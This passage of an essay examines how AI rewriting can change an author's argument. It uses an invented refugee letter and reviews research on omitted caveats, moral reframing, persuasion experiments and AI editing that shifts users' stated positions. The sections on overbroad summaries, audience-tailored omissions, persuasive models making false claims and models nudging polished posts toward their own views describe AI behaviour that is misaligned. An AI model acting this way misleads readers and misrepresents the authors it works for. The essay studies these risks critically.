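The measure is strict. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as a generalisation, just as dropping the 26-week limit does, though many readers would forgive the first change. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The direction of the errors is still relevant to the refugee letter, because they nearly always made the claim broader.

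Cautious wording is not a reliable sign that the caveats have been kept. The overbroad summaries often contained "may" or "suggests". Kim and colleagues found that AI essays favoured hedged generalities, while human writers more often named a particular case or measure. An adapted letter could therefore say that the programme "may, on balance, help the town" and sound more careful than the original, yet omit the author's one condition, which concerned the teachers.

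### A missing cost

C4, the 40 pounds, differs because it is what the neighbour would give up. Most people will agree that safety matters more than local savings if nobody mentions an amount. Once the amount is included, agreeing means being willing to spend 40 pounds a year on someone else's safety. The neighbour might accept this at 40 pounds and refuse at 90, or refuse at 40. If the letter leaves out the figure, the neighbour agrees to a different trade-off from the one the author proposed, and may feel cheated when the bill arrives.

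Leaving out the figure also hurts the author, because C7 then reads like a platitude. By admitting the cost, the author showed that they had considered it and still thought the programme worthwhile.

The essays that Kim and colleagues collected offer only thin evidence on whether AI models tend to drop concessions, such as admissions of cost, because the models were writing from scratch and had no author's concessions to preserve. The researchers automatically labelled each paragraph by its role in the argument and recorded what came next. In the *New York Times* debates, models followed a concession with a proposal 28.5% of the time, compared with 14.6% for human writers. That might mean that models move on quickly from awkward points. But in longer *Boston Review* essays, the rates were much closer, at 11.7% for models and 9.3% for humans, and the automatic labels matched the researchers'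 own for only about half the paragraphs.

### Whether readers notice

Khatiwada and colleagues tested how readers respond when an AI leaves things out. They had AI models write four versions of an article about FEMA, the American disaster agency. Two versions were balanced and two were one-sided, and one of each pair was neutral and the other emotional. Each version was read by 45 American readers, and another 45 read the original.

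On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the imbalance of the arguments at 5.42 for the neutral one-sided version, 5.27 for the neutral balanced version and 5.33 for the original, so removing the other side's arguments made almost no difference to the ratings. The researchers then told readers of the AI versions that an AI had altered the article, and showed them the original. Even then, the group that had read the neutral one-sided version reported the least distortion of the four, although the differences were too small to be reliable.

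This is weak evidence that readers can't detect omissions. The versions may have been too similar. An automatic measure of how evenly each text mixed its viewpoints gave 1.40 and 1.37 for the balanced versions and 1.30 and 1.22 for the one-sided ones. Some readers may also not have been paying attention. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written comments because they were copied, incoherent, off topic, too short or apparently written by a chatbot. Readers of the original article also rated it as both fairly trustworthy and fairly unbalanced, as one would expect if they were clicking near the same point on every scale.

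Still, it would be surprising if readers who hadn't seen the original were good at noticing missing facts. The political scientists who reviewed the rewritten articles did find some, but they were told to reread the original before judging each version. The refugee letter's author can make the same comparison, but the neighbour, like the ordinary readers, sees only the rewrite.

### Cutting for length or for the audience

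An author can see what is missing by comparing the rewrite with the original, but can't tell from that whether the AI cut it for length or because this audience would object to it. To find out, the author can compare rewrites for different audiences.

Authors can check why an AI left material out by listing the points each audience is likely to object to, then asking for versions of equal length. If the word limit caused the cuts, all the versions should omit much the same things. If each version omits what its own readers would dislike, the AI is probably cutting to suit them.

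Suppose the author wants to shorten the 57-word refugee letter to 33 words for each of two audiences, a taxpayers' association and the volunteers who teach the newcomers English. The taxpayers will dislike the price, and the volunteers will dislike the condition about teachers because it could end a programme they spend their evenings on. Here are two invented results.

**Taxpayers' version**

> On balance, the council should renew its refugee programme for two years. People fleeing danger are owed safety whatever they can contribute. The programme works only if the school gets two more teachers.

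**Volunteers' version**

> On balance, the council should renew its refugee programme for two years. People fleeing danger are owed safety whatever they can contribute. The programme costs each household in town 40 pounds a year.

| Commitment | Taxpayers' version | Volunteers' version |
|---|---|---|
| C1: renew for two years | keeps | keeps |
| C2: safety owed whatever they can contribute | keeps | keeps |
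| C3: includes those who cannot work | drops | drops |
| C4: 40 pounds per household a year | drops | keeps |
| C5: only with two more teachers | keeps | drops |
| C6: "on balance" | keeps | keeps |
| C7: safety above local savings | drops | drops |

Both versions omit C3 and C7, which the word limit can explain. Some taxpayers might object to helping people who cannot work, but the volunteers wouldn't, and their version omits that sentence too. The omissions of the cost and the condition are more suspicious. Each version uses its last 11 words for the drawback its readers will mind less and omits the one they will mind more, although either would have fit.

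An editor choosing by relevance would have done the reverse, because the price matters most to the taxpayers and the volunteers have most to lose if the school finds no teachers. An AI that keeps what bears on each reader's decision should therefore produce the opposite pattern from one that cuts whatever the reader would resist, which helps to tell the two apart.

One pair of texts proves little, since a chatbot can give a different answer each time. If an AI tossed a coin to decide whether each version kept the price or the condition, the suspicious pattern would appear in one pair out of four, but in five pairs in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. A third version of the same length, written for a general reader, is also useful. If that version drops the price too, the AI may simply treat the price as a minor detail.

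The comparison fails when the audiences share an objection. If the volunteers also resented the 40 pounds, both versions might drop it, and selective omission would look like a cut for length. The author needs audiences likely to object to different things.

None of the three studies of AI writing described above made this comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't specify an audience, and they note that a model told to write as an expert or a marketer might generalise at a different rate. Their results make it plausible that an AI will drop caveats, but they don't establish how often it tailors its cuts to the reader.

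### The defence that every short text omits

A defender of the two short versions could point out that every text leaves things out. The original letter doesn't mention how many refugees would come or who would pay the two teachers. An author who sets a 33-word limit has accepted that some content will be cut.

An omission is therefore not a fault in itself. Readers also adjust their expectations to the kind of text. They don't expect a placard reading "Renew the refugee programme" to list the costs, so they infer very little when the costs are missing. They place more trust in a letter that includes reasons and a drawback, so an omission there misleads them more.

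But agreeing to lose something is different from agreeing to lose whatever each reader would object to. The author of the refugee letter accepted a word limit, and the limit doesn't explain why the taxpayers lost the price while the volunteers lost the condition. Nor did it force the AI to choose between them, because both fit into 33 words:

> The council should renew its refugee programme for two years, at a cost of 40 pounds per household a year, provided the school gets two more teachers. People fleeing danger are owed safety regardless of what they can contribute.

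This version drops C3, C6 and C7, and an author might reasonably want the ranking back. But the author could send it to both groups. The taxpayers would learn the price, the volunteers would learn the condition, and any objections would be to something the author had proposed.

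## Experiments on audiences: what reframed arguments achieve

An author might accept an adapted version that departs from the original if it persuades many more people. Psychologists test whether such versions are more persuasive by giving randomly chosen groups of readers different arguments for the same policy, then asking how much they support it. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who later wrote the review of moral reframing that includes the patriotic case for same-sex marriage, ran several of the early experiments. More recently, researchers have had AI models reframe the arguments, with mixed results.

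### Arguments written for the other side

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, recruited 308 Americans online and gave each of them one of three texts. The care text described the harm people do to nature and urged readers to protect it, as most environmental campaigns do. The purity text described how contaminated nature had become and urged readers to clean it up. The neutral text was a history of neckties. Both appeals argued for the same cause and ended with things readers could do to help, but they differed in their pictures as well as in the value they appealed to. The care text showed tree stumps and a barren coral reef, while the purity text showed a forest covered in rubbish and someone drinking dirty water.

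Conservatives who read the purity text expressed more concern for the environment than those who read either of the other texts, and about as much as liberals did. These conservatives were also more convinced that humans are causing global warming. Liberals gave similar answers whichever text they read.

Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, extended the idea to other issues and to liberal audiences. In two of the paper's six studies, volunteers wrote arguments for the other side and seldom reframed them. In the other four, participants read articles of about 260 to 350 words that the researchers wrote. The table lists these four experiments with the environmental one. It shows how many points higher support was among readers of the reframed argument, for the group that would usually oppose the position. The 2015 experiments used a scale from 1 to 5.

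| Position argued for | Usual reason | New reason | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment | people are harming it | people are contaminating it | conservatives: 0.60 above the usual argument, 0.39 above a neutral text |
| Universal health care | coverage is a basic right | uninsured people mean more disease | conservatives: 0.26 above the usual argument |
| High military spending | the military unites the nation | the military helps poor people to equal standing | liberals: 0.52 above the usual argument |
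| Same-sex marriage | all citizens deserve equal treatment | same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | conservatives: 0.58 above the usual argument, 0.52 above a neutral text |
| English as the official language | not tested | immigrants will face less discrimination | liberals: 0.42 above a neutral text |

The health care result is the weakest, because a difference of 0.26 could easily be due to chance. The new argument had a clearer effect on support for the Affordable Care Act (ObamaCare), raising that support by 0.38 points.

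The marriage experiment is the most informative of the four from 2015 because it included the usual argument about equal treatment, a reframed patriotic argument and a neutral article about skiing. Conservatives who read the usual argument supported same-sex marriage about as much as those who read about skiing, so the patriotic argument seems to have won people over rather than just avoided annoying them. But the estimated gain is rough. It is 0.52 on this scale, or 13 points out of 100, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) runs from half a point to more than 25.

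Some of the readers labeled "conservative" were also close to the political center. The analysis estimates how someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant would respond. Because the volunteers leaned left, that person scored only 4.4 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the middle. Someone one standard deviation to the left scored about 1.9 in the military and language experiments. These studies therefore provide better evidence about committed liberals than about committed conservatives.

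Reframing doesn't always work. Feinberg and Willer mention other researchers' earlier study, in which it worked inconsistently and only on conservatives, perhaps because the arguments were a single sentence long. They also tested the few reframed arguments their volunteers wrote. The ones conservatives wrote for liberals were more persuasive than ordinary arguments, but the ones liberals wrote for conservatives were not.

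### Which reason the audience accepts

In all these experiments, the reframed text kept the recommendation but gave a different reason for it, much as Version B of the refugee letter does. The change is starkest in the health care article, where an advocate who believes that everyone has a right to treatment would be signing a text that presents uninsured people as unclean and infected. The two reasons also cover different patients, since fear of infection gives readers no reason to pay for treating a broken hip, which a right to treatment would include.

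In the military experiment, Feinberg and Willer also checked whether readers had accepted the new reason. Liberals who read the fairness argument scored 0.63 points higher on questions such as whether the military helps to reduce inequality. This belief statistically explained part of their greater support for military spending. That is what one would expect if the argument had worked as intended, but it doesn't prove that the belief came before the support.

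If it did, an author who wants a strong military for national greatness has gained allies who want one to help the poor. Those allies might change their minds if a scholarship scheme reduced inequality more cheaply.

Feinberg and Willer also worry that appealing to the other side's values could strengthen those values. For example, liberals who defend same-sex marriage on conservative principles may make those principles more respectable, and conservatives can then use them to support other policies. The experiments didn't test this.

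The marriage experiment also suggests a drawback to using one text for everyone. Liberals who read the patriotic argument supported same-sex marriage 0.44 points less than liberals who read about equal treatment, although neither group differed reliably from liberals who read about skiing. A reframed letter might therefore do worse than the original with readers who already share the author's values.

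### Canvassers who listen first

Feinberg and Willer guessed their readers' values from their politics. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* describes a field experiment that relied less on guesswork. Fifty-two canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, part of an organisation that provides abortions and campaigns for access to them, spoke to 1,034 voters. The canvassers listened for the moral values each voter expressed and tailored their appeal to those values, so they could give different voters different reasons to support the same cause.

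*Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* reports large effects on voters' interest in taking action and "some evidence of changes in policy attitudes". An earlier study of long canvassing conversations found no effect on attitudes to abortion. The tailoring may have helped, but the two studies involved different canvassers and voters, which could also explain the difference in results.

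The result was stronger for interest in taking action, which can grow without anyone changing sides. A voter who already supported access to abortion could become more interested in acting after hearing it defended in terms of a value they cared about. Listening first also gives a canvasser a chance to find a value they share with the voter.

### A chatbot told to match each person's values

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this kind of conversation. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to chat with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. Everyone had already completed a questionnaire on the five moral foundations. The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's scores and told it to argue for transgender rights in terms of the values that mattered most to that person. Each conversation lasted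 about six exchanges.

People who had chatted with GPT-4o rated their feelings towards transgender people 4 to 5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. Their stated willingness to take actions such as signing a petition was also higher, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Their agreement with statements about equal rights and legal protection rose by only about half as much.

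A week later, the researchers could no longer reliably distinguish any of these effects from zero. Fewer than half of the participants answered the second survey, so the researchers could have missed a small lasting effect. By contrast, Feinberg and Willer cite a study in which reframed appeals to recycle still influenced conservatives after 14 weeks.

Dropouts could also bias the immediate results. About 12% of the people assigned to the conversation left before answering the questions, compared with 1.5% of the others. If those who left were mostly people the chatbot had irritated, the average among those who stayed would look too favourable. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about those who left, only the effect on willingness to act remained positive.

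The trial can't show that matching values was what persuaded people, because no group chatted with an AI that made a general argument. GPT-4o also didn't match values very well. Crabtree and colleagues had another AI model label the values in each conversation, and it labelled fairness as the main one in about nine in ten. GPT-4o emphasised both of a person's top two foundations in 36% of conversations, one of them in 48% and neither in 16%. It gave loyalty, authority and purity somewhat more weight with people who cared about them, but it still usually argued from fairness and care.

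An advocate of transgender rights may well argue from fairness and care already. If so, GPT-4o often kept that advocate's reasons despite its instructions. Some of the persuasion may have come from ordinary arguments made patiently in conversation.

There is some evidence that matching helped. People whose top two foundations matched GPT-4o's emphasis warmed to transgender people by about 5 points more than people with no match, after the researchers adjusted for politics, initial feelings and other differences. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how well each person was matched. People who care most about fairness were more likely to get a match by default, and although the researchers adjusted for this too, people who are easy to match may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

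### Facts against moral reframing

A much larger set of experiments directly compared moral reframing with other strategies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. In most groups, participants then discussed the position with a model instructed to argue for it and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

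The researchers fixed the position in advance and varied the model's strategy at random. They told some models only to be as persuasive as possible and gave others a specific strategy, such as telling stories, presenting plenty of facts and evidence, or linking the position to the person's core moral values.

The basic instruction shifted people's views by 8.34 percentage points on average, and the instruction to use facts shifted them by 10.60. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

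Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation separately. The personalised systems used the participant's initial opinion and their explanation for it, and in some studies also details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. On these figures, telling a model about the reader helped much less than telling it to use evidence.

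The number of facts may explain much of the difference between strategies. The more checkable claims a strategy led models to make, the more it tended to persuade, with each extra claim going along with a gain of about 0.3 points. A model that spends its turns discussing someone's values has less room for facts. (The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to make more false claims.)

### Why the results differ

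These findings don't necessarily contradict Feinberg and Willer's, because the two sets of experiments made different comparisons. Feinberg and Willer compared a reframed argument with the usual moral argument or with an irrelevant text, such as a history of neckties. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with whatever a capable model chose to write when told to persuade, which could include facts, stories and moral appeals together. A reframed argument could easily be more persuasive than an irrelevant text but less persuasive than what the model chose to write.

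Averages can also hide an effect. In the marriage experiment, the patriotic argument was more effective than the other argument among conservatives and less effective among liberals, so the two were almost equally effective for a participant with average political views. The figures for each strategy in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also combine people who initially agreed with people who initially disagreed.

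This explanation is only partial, though, because the models were supposed to suit the argument to each person, whereas Feinberg and Willer gave both sides the same text. If the models had matched people's values well, the average should have reflected it, but the match may have been poor. The models received no moral foundations scores, and in conversations without personalisation they had to infer people's values from the chat. Even when it had people's scores in the prejudice trial, GPT-4o, one of the models in these experiments, often missed their main values.

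The choice of issues probably matters too. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports two studies in which moral appeals worked better than non-moral ones on people who already saw the issue in moral terms, and worse on people who didn't. Feinberg and Willer mostly chose issues on which Americans have strong moral views, such as same-sex marriage. The 707 British issues covered a much wider range, including mortgage rates and public sector pay, where a moral appeal might seem out of place.

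Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the strategies only in conversations, where a person can object or ask for evidence and a model with plenty of facts can respond. In a separate comparison, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The refugee letter is a fixed message, like Feinberg and Willer's articles. Neither set of experiments tests whether a reframed letter would persuade the neighbour better than a letter full of evidence.

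Even so, changing the moral argument may not be the best way to win agreement. Evidence for the original reason, such as a report on the danger the refugees have fled, might persuade readers as well as a new reason about jobs, and the author wouldn't have to pretend to hold another value.

### Whether the issue still seems moral

People can oppose a policy without thinking it is morally wrong. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) studied how arguments affect whether people see an issue in moral terms. They ran three experiments with American adults. The first, completed by 2,151 people, concerned technology for crime surveillance. The second and third, completed by 1,590 and 1,015 people, concerned algorithms that help companies choose whom to hire.

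All the persuasive texts opposed the technology. The moral texts argued that it could harm people, treat them unfairly or violate their freedom, while the non-moral texts argued that it was expensive and inefficient. A control group read only a neutral description. Participants then rated their support for the technology and how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs.

Both kinds of argument turned people against the technology. But the moral arguments made people see their position as more of a moral matter, while the non-moral arguments made them see it as less of one, though only marginally in the first experiment. In the third experiment, the moral arguments also made people less willing to compromise. One measure of this was a game in which participants' choices affected their pay.

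Of these experiments, Kodapanakkal and colleagues' is the closest to the choice between the refugee letter's argument from duty and Version B's argument from jobs. Their results suggest that Version B might win the neighbour's support while making the programme seem less like a moral question. The neighbour might then stop supporting it in a bad year for the town.

Some authors might prefer a message that makes the subject seem less like a moral issue. A council divided over refugees may need people willing to compromise, and Kodapanakkal and colleagues warn that moral arguments can deepen political divisions. But an author who wants the neighbour to accept a duty has less reason to welcome such a message.

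The comparison with the letter is imperfect because hiring algorithms were fairly new to most people, whereas the neighbour probably already has a moral view of refugees that one letter is unlikely to change. The experiments also measured how moral an issue seemed, not which value people thought was at stake. Someone who came to oppose surveillance because it causes harm could give the same answers as someone who came to oppose it because it violates liberty. The measure would also not detect a change from equality to patriotism in an argument about marriage.

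### Support for a policy and agreement with its author

Nearly all these experiments measured success by support for a policy, a cause or a group of people, which suits a campaign that needs votes. But none of the researchers asked readers about new cases, as the new-cases test would require, or checked whether readers of a reframed argument had come to accept the original reason it replaced.

The same experiments could answer both questions with a few more items. Researchers could give each of three groups of readers either the original refugee letter, Version A or Version B, and ask whether the council should renew the programme. They could then ask about the retired couple, the electrician and renewal at 90 pounds a year. If readers of Version B answered as its argument about jobs implies, they would have accepted the author's recommendation because of a value the author doesn't hold.

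All three groups might instead give the same answers. People don't form their views of refugees from a single letter, and someone persuaded by the argument about jobs may still feel that the town should shelter the couple. They may also forget the argument and remember only that they support the programme. In that case, replacing the reason would damage the neighbour's later judgements less than the logic of Version B suggests, although the letter would still misstate why its author wants the programme renewed.

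## Surveys of advocates: willingness to argue from values they do not share

Some authors will argue from a value they don't hold if it wins the vote, while others would rather lose. Feinberg and Willer looked into this briefly at the end of *From Gulf to Bridge*. They showed 171 liberals a reframed and an ordinary argument for same-sex marriage, and 105 conservatives a similar pair for military spending. Of the liberals, 64% thought the reframed argument would persuade opponents better, and 80% of those said they would use it. The figures for conservatives were 85% and 94%.

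About half of all the liberals and 80% of the conservatives rated the reframed argument as more persuasive and were also willing to use it. But the question about persuasiveness came first, which may have nudged people towards the persuasive text, and nobody asked those who refused why.

### A choice between two messages

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, tried to fill both gaps. They recruited 249 American liberals online, all at least moderately concerned about the environment. Participants imagined working for a non-profit that promotes environmental policies through community workshops. They could choose between two messages to open a session for local people who were more conservative and less worried about the environment.

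Both messages favoured protecting the environment and were almost the same length. The liberal message mentioned care and the effect of pollution on poor communities, and blamed "greedy corporations". The reframed message appealed to loyalty, authority, purity and national pride.

Most participants (182, or 73%) chose the reframed message, although people seldom write such arguments unprompted. Authors who get a reframed argument from a chatbot may therefore behave more like these participants than like Feinberg and Willer's volunteers, who had to write their own.

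After choosing a message, participants rated possible reasons for their choice from 1 to 7. Four reasons were about effectiveness, for example that the message was the most likely to change the group's attitudes. Four were about what the researchers call moral authenticity, for example that the message best matched the participant's beliefs and values.

Each extra point for authenticity multiplied the odds of choosing the liberal message by 1.53, and each extra point for effectiveness multiplied them by 0.61. For someone with the average 27% chance of choosing the liberal message, one more point for authenticity would raise it to about 36%, while one more point for effectiveness would lower it to about 18%. How strongly people identified with environmentalists made no clear difference.

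Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla conclude that people support reframing because they think it works and oppose it because they want to be true to themselves. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. A liberal who picked the liberal message for any reason could truthfully agree that it was closest to their values, but few liberals who picked the other message could say the same about it. The question itself therefore creates some of the link between authenticity and refusing to reframe. Participants also gave their reasons after choosing, when people tend to look for a justification.

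Participants in the survey also couldn't choose to give both reasons, as Version A does, or to say openly that they were borrowing the audience's values. Some of the 27% who refused might have accepted one of these options, and some of the 73% might have preferred one.

### What participants meant by integrity

The researchers also asked participants how they felt about the message they had chosen and how they would feel about using the other one. Participants rated three positive feelings (comfortable with myself, content, sincere) and three negative ones (disgusted with myself, impure, dishonest) on a scale from 1, "not at all", to 5, "extremely". The table gives the average ratings.

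| Participants | Positive feelings: liberal message | Positive feelings: reframed message | Negative feelings: liberal message | Negative feelings: reframed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 who chose the liberal message | 3.75 | 3.17 | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| 182 who chose the reframed message | 3.27 | 3.09 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Even people who chose the reframed message felt slightly better about the one they turned down, but hardly anyone reported feeling very disgusted or dishonest. Most of these participants had a mild preference for integrity that they were willing to set aside.

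A few felt more strongly. One participant disliked patriotic appeals so much that they said, "I'd be embarrassed for myself if I used it". Another thought the reframed message might work better in some communities but rejected it because "it felt too disingenuous". This participant objected that the message put America first, although environmental problems are global. That objection is close to the new-cases test, since an argument from national pride gives no reason to care about a polluted river abroad.

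Most of the written explanations for refusing, however, were about tone. Participants found the reframed message pushy and the liberal one calmer, and some expected conservatives to see the messages the same way. Their objection was to the reframed message's effectiveness. Only 26 of the 67 wrote an explanation, so these answers can't show how common each reason was, but they suggest that integrity explains only part of the opposition.

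Those who accepted the reframed message also had different reasons, which a count of who would send it does not distinguish. One wrote that "the end goal is the same", which is the permissive view of adaptation. Another said that not being a conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either", so this person could send the message without misrepresenting their values. Others chose it out of contempt, believing that conservatives don't care about the poor.

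To measure integrity in these surveys, participants rated how dishonest they would feel arguing from values they did not share. They did not rate whether the audience would be misled about who was speaking or why. They were also speaking for an imaginary organisation, and people may be more relaxed about a workshop script than about a letter in their own name.

### Using the other side's language in public

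Liberals seem more reluctant to argue from values they do not share when their name is on the message. Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues (2026) ran five online experiments on whether people would share messages for causes they support, reported in *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces*. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*.

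The first two surveys concerned abortion and had 378 and 392 participants. Each participant read a message from an invented local organisation. The message argued either from individual rights and harm or from the sanctity of the family, social order and spiritual purity. Liberals were significantly less willing to share a message for abortion rights when it argued from family, order and purity. Conservatives were about equally willing to share either version of an anti-abortion message.

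The same pattern appeared in two larger experiments on immigration. The researchers asked some participants about posting the message on social media and others about endorsing it anonymously. There was some evidence that liberals were slightly more reluctant to post the message than to endorse it anonymously.

In the last experiment, liberals tended to think that sharing such language would spread conservative values, and those who thought so were less willing to share it. This worry differs from feeling insincere, because an advocate could believe every word of a patriotic appeal and still not want to make patriotism more influential. The link is only a correlation, and most of the sharing was hypothetical.

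These liberals had a different task from the 73% in Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's survey, which may be why they seem less flexible. They were deciding what to show their own followers and had not been asked to win over conservatives. Similarly, an author might be willing to send Version B to one neighbour but embarrassed to see it on the town's noticeboard.

The conservatives' indifference doesn't prove that they care less about integrity. If conservatives rely on all five moral foundations, as moral foundations theory holds, an argument from compassion or rights draws on a value they already have. A fairer test would give them an argument from a value they reject.

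### When the wrong person reads the message

An adapted version of an argument can reach people it wasn't meant for, which is a practical problem as well as an embarrassing one. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) tested how voters react to appeals aimed at their own group and at other groups. They found that voters rarely preferred a targeted appeal to a general one, and that voters outside the target group penalised the candidate enough to cancel any gains.

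Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note* gives an example from the study in which an invented candidate called Williams promised either to work hard for the middle class or to represent the interests of Latinos. On a scale from 0 to 100, Latinos rated him about the same either way, but non-Latinos who saw the promise to Latinos rated him about 25 points lower than those who saw the promise to the middle class.

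Hersh estimates that a quarter of the people campaigns target as Latino don't identify as Latino. If those people react like other non-Latinos, the campaign loses about 6 points on average across everyone it targets. To break even, it would need to gain more than 8 points from each voter it identified correctly, and in this case it gained almost nothing.

*When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011), found one appeal that did win support. Born-again Christians were over 20 points more likely to support a Republican who promised to work for religious conservatives than one who promised to work for the middle class. A Democrat who made the same promise to religious conservatives gained no support from them, perhaps because they didn't believe it.

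Credibility may matter for reframed arguments too. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla discuss an experiment by Voelkel and colleagues in which conservatives gave more support to a fictional Democrat who defended his economic policies with conservative values. But those participants had read that he held such values. An author who sends Version B can't count on the same trust if the neighbour knows them well.

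The promises that Hersh and Schaffner tested are only loosely comparable to a reframed letter. A promise to work for Latinos may suggest to everyone else that they will come second, which an argument about jobs does not. Peterson and Simonovits's *Costly Values* (2017) is a closer comparison because it varied how a politician justified a position on tax. Justifications based on evidence or values made only small differences among the people they were aimed at, and could reduce support among others who heard them.

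Kang (2024), in *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, showed 1,137 American adults different sets of emails and television advertisements for a fictional Senate candidate, based on those of a real campaign. Kang concludes that politicians may benefit or suffer when a message reaches voters it wasn't aimed at. The refugee author might also gain if Version A reached an unintended reader, since someone with no interest in the town's promises would still read about the duty and the cost.

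### When an author seems to have changed position

A reader who sees two versions may also wonder what the author really thinks. The nearest evidence concerns leaders who change their minds. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) compared reactions to leaders who abandoned a moral stance with reactions to leaders who abandoned a pragmatic one, on issues including the death penalty and same-sex marriage. Audiences saw a moral stance as a stronger commitment that leaders should not break, and derided those who broke it as hypocrites.

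These findings apply more directly when an AI turns a practical argument into a moral one than when an author sends different reasons to different people. Sending different reasons isn't a change of position, so the findings don't show that readers would call that author a hypocrite. Suppose a resident supports the refugee programme only because the financial figures look good, and an AI rewrites the resident's letter for a church group to say that the town has a sacred duty to continue it. If the figures worsen and the resident changes sides, the church group will probably judge this more harshly than if the letter had been about money.

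Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that studies of this kind leave out details people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. Two versions of a letter probably leave out such details too. A neighbour who finds both would want to know whether the author believed both reasons, and a sentence in each letter saying whose reasons it gives could answer that.

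### Whether delegating the rewrite weakens the objection

The integrity objection might be weaker when an author asks an AI for "a version for someone who cares about prosperity", because the author hasn't composed an argument they don't believe. People sign petitions that others wrote, and politicians read out speeches by their staff, without being accused of fraud. An AI can also suggest many reasons quickly. It may find one that appeals to the audience and that the author also believes, and then the objection doesn't apply.

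However, the neighbour receives the letter under the author's name and will expect the author to stand by its reasons, whoever drafted them. Politicians can use a speechwriter's words because people expect them to agree with what they say. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's participants felt a little better about using the liberal message, even though they had written neither message. The difference might have been larger if they had written the messages themselves, but the survey had no such group for comparison.

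The second answer seems right about responsibility, and the first may be right about feelings. Delegating the writing can make an author more comfortable without making the letter more accurate about what they value. The discomfort is also useful, because someone typing "newcomers fill vacant jobs" may notice that this isn't why they support the programme. With an AI draft, they have to notice it while reading.

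Surveys can't show whether advocates would approve an AI's rewrite in practice. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla showed participants both messages, so they could compare the moral language directly. They also excluded 17 people who failed at least three of four questions about what the messages contained. That is sensible when studying preferences, because a preference between two texts means little if someone hasn't read them. But an author using a chatbot may see only the new version, and can send it without reading it carefully. Someone who would reject the new version after comparing it with the original might well approve it on its own.

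## Tests of whether rewriting preserves the author's position

An author who sends an AI's rewrite without comparing it to the original is relying on the AI to preserve their stance and its strength. The risk seems small for modest requests such as "polish this" or "fix the grammar". Three groups of researchers examined this risk in 2026 without asking the AI to write for a particular audience, so their results show how much a position can change without any tailoring.

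### Polishing posts on contested topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models edit what people had written about 13 topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models improved short Twitter posts in one task and turned single-sentence arguments from the internet into posts in the other. The researchers used ordinary requests, such as "Make the following post more engaging", and always instructed the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

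The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each topic, five classifiers compared a text's embedding with the average embedding of human texts in favour and the average of human texts against. The closer the text was to the first average relative to the second, the higher its score. The researchers then combined the five scores.

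The bias of a rewrite is its score minus the score of the original. Suppose a supporter's post goes from 0.70 to 0.78 and an opponent's from 0.20 to 0.28. The bias is +0.08 in both cases, but rewriting makes the supporter sound more committed and the opponent less committed.

Tsirtsis and colleagues report the direction of the bias in most detail for Google's Gemma 3 12B. On average, it moved Twitter posts towards approval of abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards acknowledging climate change. Atheism was the only topic on which it moved them towards disapproval. The other models and the other task showed broadly similar patterns, including a shift towards gun control, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no reliable bias.

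The researchers also asked each model for its own statement on each topic and scored that too. Models tended to push posts towards the views they expressed themselves, but the correlation between opinion and bias was 0.41, so differences in opinion account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion but still tended to move other people's posts against it. An author therefore can't reliably use a chatbot's stated opinion of refugees to predict which way it will push the refugee letter.

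### Opinion or tone

Polishing may make hostile posts politer, which could explain why one model favoured both Clinton and Trump. A purely political bias would not easily explain that result. A post calling a politician a crook might come back expressing "serious concerns", and the classifiers could score it as more favourable although the author's opinion is just as low. If religious posts are warmer in tone than posts defending atheism, the same effect could explain the result on atheism. Human raters could have tested this explanation, but the study had none, a gap that Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge.

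The classifiers' accuracy in identifying which side a post takes doesn't prove that a score of 0.78 means stronger support than a score of 0.70. They identified the correct side for 86.6% of the Twitter posts overall, ranging from 81.6% for feminism to 92.0% for climate change. But the main analysis leaves out every rewrite that changed sides, so the remaining differences are all of degree. It excludes those rewrites because a user would be unlikely to post one, though including them gave similar results.

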